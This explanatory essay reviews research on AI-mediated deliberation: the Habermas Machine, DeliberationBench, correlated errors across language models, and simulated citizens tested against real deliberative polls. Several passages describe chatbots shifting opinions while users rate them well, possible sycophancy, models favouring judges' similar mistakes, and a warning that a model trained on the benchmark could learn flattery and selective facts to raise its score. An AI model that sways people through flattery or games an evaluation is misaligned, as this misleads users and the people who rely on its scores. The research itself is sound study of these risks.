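Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could be due to chance.

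Support for reducing the prison population rose 15 points, more than the 11-point influence effect in the worked example at the start. The rise could mean that people in Britain tend to favour fewer prisoners once they have considered each other's opinions. But the same model drafted the statements for every group, so a bias in its drafting could also have pushed all the groups the same way. No comparable assembly discussed the nine questions without the machine, so the before-and-after figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

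### What the ratings validate

High ratings show that the machine can find statements people like, but not that people would have arrived at the same view without it. Suppose a group disagrees about lowering the voting age to 16. One candidate statement proposes a trial in local elections, and another proposes keeping the age at 18 but teaching more politics in schools. Four of the five members would endorse either. The machine shows them the first and correctly predicts that four will endorse it, but the same prediction would have been correct for the second. As with a public forecast that has several fixed points, a correct prediction doesn't show how much the predictor influenced the group's conclusion.

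People can also agree with a statement without believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay by several of the same researchers, defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. Tessler and colleagues note that someone may endorse a statement because the process seemed fair. A model could therefore predict these ratings accurately even if it could not predict what people would approve of on reflection.

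Three of the study's controls bear on whether the machine influenced the outcome.

In the first, another 245 participants wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, some from a version of the machine that was given the critiques and some from a version that wasn't. They preferred the statements that took account of the critiques. This is good evidence that the machine's output depends on what people tell it and that people don't just prefer whatever comes later, though it doesn't rule out that the machine also adds something of its own.

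In the second control, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement within their groups fell by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that mediation reduces disagreement more than exposure to other people's views does. This is a problem for a test of reflective endorsement, because it suggests that people converged because of the statements and wouldn't have done so just from learning what the others thought. But the people in this control were a separate cohort and wrote no critiques, so part of the difference could come from the extra thinking that critiques require.

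The third was a statistical check for slant. If the machine had pushed people towards one side, groups that saw more statements on that side should have moved further towards it. The relationship was not significant, either for statements favouring the majority or, in the citizens' assembly, for those favouring the "agree" side. Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence that bias in the model did not cause the common shifts. But the estimate for the assembly was positive (0.11, standard error 0.07), so a modest effect remains possible. A correlation can only detect slant that varies between discussions, so it could miss a slant that all the statements shared. The check also places statements only on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so it doesn't measure which reasons they stress, and reasons accounted for much of the effect in the persuasion experiments.

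The missing comparison is a randomly assigned group that spends the same time writing opinions and criticizing other people's, but never reads a mediator's draft. Because the machine produces many candidate statements for every question, researchers could also run a more targeted test, showing some groups the predicted winner and others a candidate with almost the same predicted support. If people's positions afterwards depended on which statement they had read, the choice of draft would have helped determine the outcome.

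### Who controls the draft

The case for the machine is that its material comes from the participants. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform people and only looks for common ground among those who are already informed. That sets it apart from a briefing. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In surveys, they said they had usually influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The surveys are weaker evidence than the measurements of the statements, since people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

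Critics object to the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several of their objections. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's understanding of deliberation, because Habermas never argued that deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the target, the training data and the method of combining preferences all contain a view of what deliberation is for.

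A predecessor of the machine could combine people's predicted approval in different ways, and the designer's choice of rule can determine which statement the group reads even when every prediction is correct. Suppose five members' predicted scores are 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2 for one statement and all 6 for another. A rule that maximizes the average picks the first (6.8 against 6), while a rule that maximizes the lowest score picks the second.

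The later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, concedes that the machine had no special mechanism for producing diverse candidates and only avoided exact duplicates. The reward model may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or differ from those in the training data, and its errors could subtly bias the statements. The essay suggests showing participants the model's predictions about them so they can correct any errors. That would make the simulated vote more accurate, but it would not add positions that the first model never drafted.

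Training could add to the machine's influence. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on those participants' rankings. Participants rated and ranked the statements after reading them, so a statement that persuaded them would have scored well, as would one that accurately described the views they already held. The study doesn't show that training made the machine more persuasive, but its measure of success couldn't distinguish persuasion from accurate description.

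### Minority opinions in larger groups

The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions fair weight in groups of five. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the method could in theory extend to hundreds of people, since newer models can read a thousand opinions at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that minorities would still get fair weight in larger groups. The study collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and tested how well 18 language models summarized them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority stances, and the order of the opinions also affected the results.

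These models were writing ordinary summaries, without a simulated election or critiques, so the finding doesn't contradict the earlier one. It suggests that even a capable model won't reliably treat minorities fairly without such safeguards. This matters for validation too, because if a model's summary of an assembly's first day leaves out an objection held by 10% of participants, everyone else will reflect without it on the second day. The final vote may then show more agreement than it would have if the summary had included the objection.

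The study also recruited 4,500 people to write an opinion of their own and then judge summaries. When general-purpose language models judged the same summaries, their scores correlated with the human scores at less than 0.4. The researchers trained a specialized judge that reached about 0.48 and used it to compare the 18 models. Their result on minorities therefore depends on an automatic judge that agrees only moderately with individual people. Replacing participants' ratings with a model's predictions of them presents the same difficulty.

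### Trials of AI mediators

Later experiments have tested AI in live discussions, and several include the unassisted groups that the Habermas Machine study lacked. The clearest evidence that people can rate an AI well while it influences them comes from Google DeepMind itself. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide a real budget of $7,200 among charities. In the larger of two studies, each group held one discussion without a facilitator and two with an AI, which used a different strategy each time. The AI didn't significantly improve consensus, but it shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. People preferred the discussions with an AI, and they reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which it shifted the shares. They also said it made the discussion more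 inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The analysis of the shares was exploratory, so the exact size of the shifts needs confirming, but a study that relied only on participants' ratings would have missed them.

An AI can also improve a discussion without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages in divisive political conversations, and users chose whether to send, edit or ignore each suggestion. Their conversation partners rated the conversations more highly, and positions on policy stayed the same.

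When a question has a right answer, researchers can also check whether a group reached it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, and those facts pointed to the wrong city. An AI facilitator got people to share more of what they knew, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. If the groups had been discussing values, researchers would have had no correct answer to check against and might have mistaken the increase in sharing for success.

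Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used a chatbot that asked questions instead of supplying arguments. Before a group discussion, some of their 1,173 participants spent seven minutes answering its questions about their reasons and assumptions. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups' discussions scored higher on a standard index of quality, though the improvement was fairly small. Their opinions changed mainly after the chatbot session, whereas the other groups' opinions changed after the discussion. A chatbot that only asks questions can therefore affect when people change their minds, and a poll taken between the session and the discussion would give a misleading comparison. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the same model guided the reflection and scored the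 discussions. People who had just talked with it may have written in a way that it rates highly. A second model and a human check of 108 messages supported the scores, which reduces this concern.

The type of mediator may also affect which way a group's views move. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI mediators in discussions of Dutch climate policy. The first, which is more like the Habermas Machine, summarized the conversation and looked for common ground. The second compared the discussion with a national survey, identified a kind of person whose view was missing, and presented evidence for that view. With the first mediator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the second, most groups became more moderate, and participants said it did more to balance the arguments they encountered. However, the experiment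 had only 16 students and no discussions without AI, and the researchers call the results descriptive. If a larger trial confirmed them, the same people could reach different considered views depending on whether the mediator looked for common ground or for missing views.

A Finnish trial from spring 2026 comes closer to the missing comparison. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 400 university students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The experiment separately varied whether AI helped students learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints, so one group had no AI help with either. The published abstract gives no results. When they appear, they could show whether an AI that informs people changes their attitudes more than one that drafts their common position.

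## Comparing chatbot influence with human-run deliberative polls

The Finnish researchers had to organise their own deliberations without AI, which takes time and money. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, instead compares chatbots with past deliberative polls. If talking to a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as balanced reading, expert answers and discussion do, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is benign.

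The benchmark has 65 policy proposals from four polls that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023. Each poll had between 393 and 962 American participants.

| Poll | Proposals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | 9 | Give every adult $1,000 a month |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 12 | Encourage new nuclear plants |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 8 | Use ranked choice voting in congressional elections |
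| Meta Community Forum | 36 | Let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots |

More than half of the proposals are about how chatbots should behave, so on these questions the models were discussing rules for themselves.

### The experiment

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans from an online panel. Each person rated the proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V3.1. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers needed this group to rule out that people's answers changed just because they answered twice, or that using any chatbot changed their views on chatbots.

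In the topic discussions, the researchers told the models only to keep their name and developer secret. Participants started with an editable message asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner, and the conversations lasted about ten minutes.

About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. The 0.94 counts movement in both directions, so it isn't equivalent to the similar-looking 9.4 points out of 100 in the 2025 persuasion experiments, which was net movement towards the AI's side. If half the participants went up by a point and half went down by a point, the average individual change would be 1 point, but the group's average opinion would not change.

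### Comparing the shifts

Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's net movement (the change in its average rating) after the chatbot conversations with its net movement in the deliberative poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). (The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed.) The association also held within political parties and among people with similar starting views.

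These p-values don't measure how closely the shifts matched. If they came from simple correlations across 29 and 36 proposals, both correlations would be about 0.4, and the polls' shifts would account for a little under a fifth of the variation in the chatbots' shifts. The real association is probably stronger, because random error in both sets of averages weakens the correlation.

In the control group, the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic produced the match. But the control group was only a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were less precise and a weak association could have gone undetected.

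The standard deviation of people's ratings, which measures how much they disagreed, rose after chatbot conversations by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, but fell by 0.13 after deliberation. The rise was significant compared with people's earlier ratings but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07), so discussing the topic may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't fall after the chatbot conversations (a change of +0.03, which could be chance).

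Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot may agree with each user where a political opponent would have argued, but they didn't test this. People may also soften their views when they meet someone on the other side, whatever that person says. Either way, a chatbot can reproduce part of a poll's average shift without the compromise that deliberation brought about.

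Averages and spreads can also miss changes of mind. Suppose one person rates a proposal 3 and another rates it 7, and after deliberating they swap. Both have changed their minds, but the average and the spread are the same. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this reshuffling by ranking participants by their answers before and after deliberation and comparing the two orders. It applies the measure to two large online polls, one of them the 2023 Meta forum. A similar comparison of people's answers before and after talking to a chatbot would help show whether they reconsider their positions or all shift in the same direction by similar amounts.

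### How independent the polls are

People wrote the polls' briefing materials, and experts answered participants' questions. None of the six models existed at the time, so they couldn't have produced the shifts that researchers compare them with.

Using the polls' results as a standard still needs some justification. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an article about DeliberationBench, assumes that opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. That is plausible, but participants may also go along with a confident speaker or give the answer they think the organisers want. And if the experts who chose the materials left something out, chatbots could leave out the same thing, because they learn from much of the same published research and commentary. The benchmark would then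 count a shared omission as a sign of good influence.

Even if a chatbot and a deliberative poll shift opinion in the same direction, that also doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons. Hewitt and colleagues point out that chatbots may affect beliefs through very different routes. Support for nuclear power might rise in a deliberative poll because an engineer answered people's questions about waste, and after a chatbot conversation because the model kept describing nuclear power as the sensible, modern choice.

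The correlation also doesn't show whether the shifts are the right size. Suppose three proposals gain 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points in a poll, and 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 points after chatbot conversations. The correlation is perfect, even though the chatbot added an extra point of support to every proposal. A good benchmark result therefore can't replace an estimate of the influence effect on a particular policy.

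Hewitt and colleagues don't discuss whether the models had memorized the polls' results. Memorization is less serious here than in a test of prediction, because a model that had memorized the results would still have to steer people towards them. But the models may also have learned the polls' public briefing materials, and repeating those arguments would move people in similar directions without any steering. Researchers could check by holding the chatbot conversations before a new poll and comparing the shifts in opinion once the poll's results are in.

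Hewitt and colleagues do point out that old polls go out of date. They left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the most recent poll. New polls would also solve this problem, but their participants are more likely to have already asked a chatbot about the subject.

Hewitt and colleagues list further limits. All the participants were American, and other traditions may not share the Western liberal democratic idea that deliberation is the right way to change minds. Opinion could also move in the opposite direction from the poll for a good reason, for instance because the chatbot told people something important that the briefing left out. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time and being particularly concerned about those that benefit the model's developer. Some questions in the Meta forum are obvious places to look for such differences,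 such as whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalize their answers.

They also warn developers not to train models to do well on the benchmark. A model trained to reproduce the polls' shifts could learn to use whatever moves people in the right direction, including flattery and selective facts. Its score would rise but would no longer be trustworthy. The same problem would arise if a developer used the polls to tune a predictor's briefings and then cited the match as independent evidence that the briefings were fair.

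### Six models with similar effects

The six models influenced people in much the same way. Hewitt and colleagues tested each of the 12 topics for differences between models and found a difference on only one, targets for American emissions (p = 0.01). Even if the models had identical effects, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of at least one such result in 12 tests.

But the experiment could easily have missed differences between models on single topics, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is plausible given the average changes, a comparison of two models on one proposal would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more. That is equivalent to 9 points out of 100, so the test could miss a substantial difference. The finding that the models had similar influence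 overall is more secure because it combines all the topics.

Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. How much people like a model therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it changes their views.

There are at least two explanations for the similar effects. The models may share a slant, and Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work that found political biases to be highly correlated across models. Or people may respond to the facts of an issue similarly whoever presents them. The match with the polls gives some support to the second explanation but is too loose to exclude the first. If a validation study uses a second company's model to check the first company's, agreement between the models is reassuring if people are responding to the facts but misleading if the models share a slant.

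### Shared mistakes

Questions with known answers make it easier to separate shared bias from shared knowledge. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so researchers look at how often models agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

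Having the same developer made surprisingly little difference, adding about 2 percentage points to the 60% in the first set and about 7 points in the second. Accuracy mattered more, since more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement that two models' accuracy would produce by chance.

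Some of this similarity is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Kim and colleagues calculate their chance level as if all wrong answers were equally attractive. Even so, the similarity makes a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher figure for forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. The models may well share biases, but this correlation is poor evidence of it. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. If half of the events happened and two people forecast by naming random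 numbers between 0 and 1, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75.

Similar mistakes also affect how one model judges another, a method a developer might try as a cheap way to vet a briefing. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Alibaba model judged a small model from the same family to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

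Choosing a judge from another company may not fix this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google Gemma model and the larger of two Alibaba models made more similar errors than any other pair, including the two Alibaba models. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one helped. The study compared only a few combinations, but its results suggest choosing a second model by measuring how its errors differ from the first one's.

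### Similar answers to open questions

A briefing is more like an essay than a multiple-choice test, so evidence about open-ended writing is more relevant, though less clear. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models from many developers 100 requests with no single right answer. They converted each response into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar the responses were. When different models answered the same request, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Some models also used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both opened an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

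Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this work and found that two responses to the same request typically have similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a language and a style. The lower end of the range in *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore about what different ideas would produce. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

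Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, and the rest used a wide range of images. Rivers are also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so without a human comparison group we can't tell whether the models' responses are unusually narrow.

If briefings follow the same pattern, most models will put the same argument first, and less common arguments will appear only occasionally. Asking models for originality may not help much. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or pick an unexpected approach, the responses became more varied on the numerical measures, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

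### What a second developer's model adds

A simple formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much independence a second model provides. If $N$ sources are equally accurate on average and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them is as good as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

fully independent sources. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by small models and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that level, 30 estimates from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and two are worth about 1.26.

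*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a company preprint, gives figures for 15 larger and more recent models. On a mixture of tests, the correlation between whether one model got a question wrong and whether another did was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. By the formula, two models from the same developer are worth about 1.31 independent sources, and two from different developers about 1.37. On a harder test, the figures are 1.43 and 1.45. Choosing the second model from a different developer therefore adds very little.

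These figures cover factual questions, but the errors in a briefing are mostly choices of emphasis, and nobody has a comparable correlation for those. Emphasis may vary more between companies than factual errors do, because each company trains its models to its own standards of tone and neutrality, or it may vary less, because there is no answer key for detecting a habit that all the companies share.

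Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Chen found that 67 models from 21 developers all failed the same 5% of problems in a mathematics test. That was only 17 problems, but more than twice as many as we would expect from the correlations between the models. If every model leaves the same objection out of a briefing, using more models won't add it.

Asking several models can still be useful if people check each answer instead of taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions. Someone preparing a briefing could therefore ask several models for objections and have people check every one, including any that only one model mentioned. Keeping only the objections that most models agree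 on would lose the main benefit of asking several.

A second model is a much less useful substitute for the human-authored control briefing. In the example at the start, 63% endorsed the policy after the predictor's briefing and 52% after the human one. If a briefing from another developer's model produced 61%, a researcher who treated that model as an independent control would estimate the influence effect at 2 points instead of 11, because the comparison leaves out the 9 points that both models' briefings add relative to the human one.

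## Simulated citizens tested against real deliberating panels

Deliberative polls from before ChatGPT can also test predictions, because no chatbot could have influenced the participants. Two 2026 papers compare simulated citizens with real participants, one using a Korean poll from 2017 and the other using America in One Room. The predictions mostly failed in both.

### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

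In 2017 a public committee asked a panel of South Korean citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Panel members answered before receiving any information, again after presentations and study materials, and once more after a three-day deliberative session.

Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce the poll with persona prompting, telling a language model to answer as a particular person. They took 498 records from the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent (a copy of the model playing one respondent) got that person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their answer. The agents chose a side, read a short summary of each side's arguments, chose again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

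The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side. The last two columns come from variants in which agents never saw each other's remarks, or in which the plant had a fictional name.

| | Before information | After briefing | After discussion | No contact | Fictional plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 37.3 |
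| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 43.2 |

The panel backed resuming construction, but all six models ended with a majority for halting it. The closest model missed the panel's final figure by 10 points and the furthest by 29. A prediction of no change from the first survey would have missed by 2 points.

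The panel's figures look steady because they leave out undecided people, whose share of the panel fell from 36% at the start to 3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%. The undecided people split in roughly the same proportions as those who already had a view. When Jang and colleagues let agents reserve judgment, 11% to 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, and 0% to 27% did so after the discussion.

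The models partly predicted who supports nuclear power. Where two groups of real respondents, such as men and women, differed by more than 5 points in the first survey, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. But their estimates of support within groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

The briefing lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, whereas the panel's support rose slightly at that stage. This may be partly because the agents read only about 340 Korean characters for each side, which Jang and colleagues wrote for the experiment, while the panel had presentations and much fuller materials.

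### Discussion that changes little

Discussion had surprisingly little effect on the agents' final positions. Agents that saw only their own earlier remarks finished within 9 points of those that talked in groups. In separate simulations of Korean environmental and family policy, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in groups, compared with 39% to 44% alone. Other agents' remarks had a small effect on individual groups.

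The agents also discounted arguments from their peers. Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label. With GPT-6-sol, 75% switched sides when the argument had no source, 18% when it was labeled as another participant's, and 93% when it was labeled as the agent's own last turn. Goyal and colleagues found that in real deliberative polls, the support people voiced in discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when they gave good reasons for it. Their analysis can't fully separate the effect of a remark from whatever led someone to make it, but it suggests that people respond to each other more than these agents do.

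On six of seven policy questions, simulated groups ended in nearly the same place whether the agents had started all in favour of a position, all against it or evenly split. Actual public opinion was outside the range of those end points on five of the seven. The simulations therefore seem to drift towards an answer the model is biased towards.

This matters for self-confirming validation because the same tendency could affect a briefing the model writes. GPT-6-sol's simulated panel ended at 44% for resuming, 15 points below the real one. If GPT-6-sol had also written the real panel's briefing, and its choice of facts had lowered real support to 46%, its prediction would have been off by only 2 points. Nobody has tested whether its briefing would lower support, and Hewitt and colleagues found that chatbots tend to move people in the same direction as deliberative polls.

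Prompt wording also strongly affects how much opinion change a simulation produces. In the policy simulations, adding one line that reminded agents of their starting position cut the share who changed sides from 40–50% to 0–27%. In the nuclear simulation, a similar line gave each agent its respondent's real first answer, and the final result was then within 8 points of the panel's for five of the six models. But this match came mostly from agents copying the line. When the line contradicted what an agent had just answered, the agent ended on the line's side at least 88% of the time.

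### Remembering the answer

Testing a model on an old poll risks leakage, where the model reproduces the outcome from its training data. With influence, the model helps to cause the outcome. Either can give a high score to a model with no predictive ability, but they need different checks, because hiding a poll's identity from the model addresses only leakage and a human-written control briefing addresses only influence.

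When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly which side the Korean panel had recommended, all of them answered correctly, but they produced the opposite majority when simulating citizens. To check whether recall of the real outcome had affected the simulation, the researchers renamed the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2" and removed the date and several place names. Three models stayed about where they were, with none moving more than 2 points closer to the panel's final result, and the other three moved 7, 17 and 26 points further away.

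So knowing the outcome doesn't explain why the simulations failed. It may have made some of them look better than they were, since three did worse without the real name. But the name may instead have cued legitimate knowledge of what Koreans thought about this particular plant, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The summaries also still said that construction was 28.8% complete and mentioned an earthquake in Gyeongju, so a model trained on accounts of it might have recognized the poll without the name.

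Predicting unpublished results is a cleaner test. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. Leakage is unlikely to explain its success on the unpublished studies. But a model can rank effects correctly and still get their sizes badly wrong, and a prediction that 64% will endorse a policy depends on getting the size right.

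### Partisan hostility after America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab gave five models the personal details of participants in America in One Room. The simulated participants answered questions, read balanced briefing material and answered again. The paper's main result concerns participants' ratings, from 0 to 10, of five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the opposing party.

Real participants became less hostile after the poll, by 0.21 points on average. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, by 0.50 points. The personas from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed (+0.02). GPT-5.1 and Gemini simulated all 526 participants, and the other three models simulated 100 each.

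Wali and Tayyab attribute these failures to "self-sycophancy". In their account, a model playing a Republican defers to its own stereotype of Republicans instead of to the user, and doesn't reason from the briefing. They offer three main pieces of evidence:

- GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on four of the five statements about the other party, but on only 12 of 47 policy questions.
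- When the personas read about pasta, gardening or chess instead of politics, GPT-5.1 and Gemini behaved identically. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both.
- When the statements named the parties, GPT-5.1's personas became 0.24 points more hostile to the other party and 1.09 points less hostile to their own. Gemini's became 0.34 points less hostile to the other party and 0.42 points more hostile to their own.

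A stereotype could explain GPT-5.1's results, since its personas turned against their opponents and towards their own side. It's harder to see how a stereotype would explain Gemini's results. If Wali and Tayyab scored these statements like the others, Gemini's personas became more critical of their own party, yet they call this pattern "ingroup favoritism". They acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether a model is using a stereotype or has learned which answers tend to follow which prompts.

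### Problems with the numbers

Five statements are a small basis for a general claim. Agreeing with one of them, that the other side has "good reasons", is a sign of less hostility, yet the published average counts a rise in agreement as more hostility. The table shows the change for each statement and the average with that one reverse-scored.

| Statement about the other side | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
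|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| Believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| Aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| Look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Have good reasons | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Published average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average after reversing "good reasons" | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction after the correction. But the human shift triples, and Gemini's overshoot falls from more than six times the human shift to about twice that shift. The corrected figures for Claude and Llama depend on how their personas rated the statement about good reasons.

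Another difficulty is that irrelevant texts lowered the personas' hostility by 0.75 points. An article about pasta gives nobody a reason to think better of their political opponents, so the fall must come from something other than the arguments, perhaps from having any text in the prompt. Compared with the irrelevant texts, the political briefing made GPT-5.1's personas 1.25 points more hostile and Gemini's only 0.61 points less hostile.

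Two of the statistical tests are also weak. The contrast between the party statements and the policy questions has a p-value of 0.027, which isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests, as Wali and Tayyab concede. For DeepSeek, the paper reports a test statistic of 2.47 with a p-value of 0.051, but a statistic of that size normally gives a p-value of about 0.014. Neither p-value is below the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0038, so DeepSeek's difference from people is statistically uncertain either way.

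A more serious problem is that the real participants also met their political opponents, which may reduce hostility more than any briefing does. When Wali and Tayyab added simulated group discussion, GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, closer to the human result. Gemini's overshoot, however, nearly tripled.

The policy questions are closer than hostility to what a predictor of reflective endorsement has to get right, and GPT-5.1 did better on them. Its answers moved in the wrong direction on about a quarter of the questions, compared with about half for random guessing. It still underestimated how much individuals reconsider. About one in seven of the real participants' policy answers moved by 5 points or more, while almost none of GPT-5.1's did.

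### More promising methods

Both studies put the models at a disadvantage. A model can learn little about someone's values from a short list of personal details, and the researchers ran the simulated citizens without extended reasoning. In the main experiment on America in One Room, the models could answer only with a number. When Gemini was allowed to reason step by step, it no longer moved in the wrong direction on any of the party statements, but it still overshot by a factor of nearly six on the published averages.

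Simulations are more accurate when they draw on richer information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each about their lives. They then tested how often simulations of these people answered a long-running national survey the same way the people themselves did.

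| Basis for the simulation | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, since people don't always agree with themselves. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, an article about an earlier version of the work, reports accuracy as 85% of this ceiling. By the same measure, the best simulation in the table reaches about 95%.

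These predictions are about what people think now, not what they would think after a briefing. Park and colleagues also examined eight distortions in simulations, including exaggerating the effects of experiments, as several models did with America in One Room. On the typical distortion, combining interviews and surveys closed about half of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people, and training a model on other participants' answers closed about 70%.

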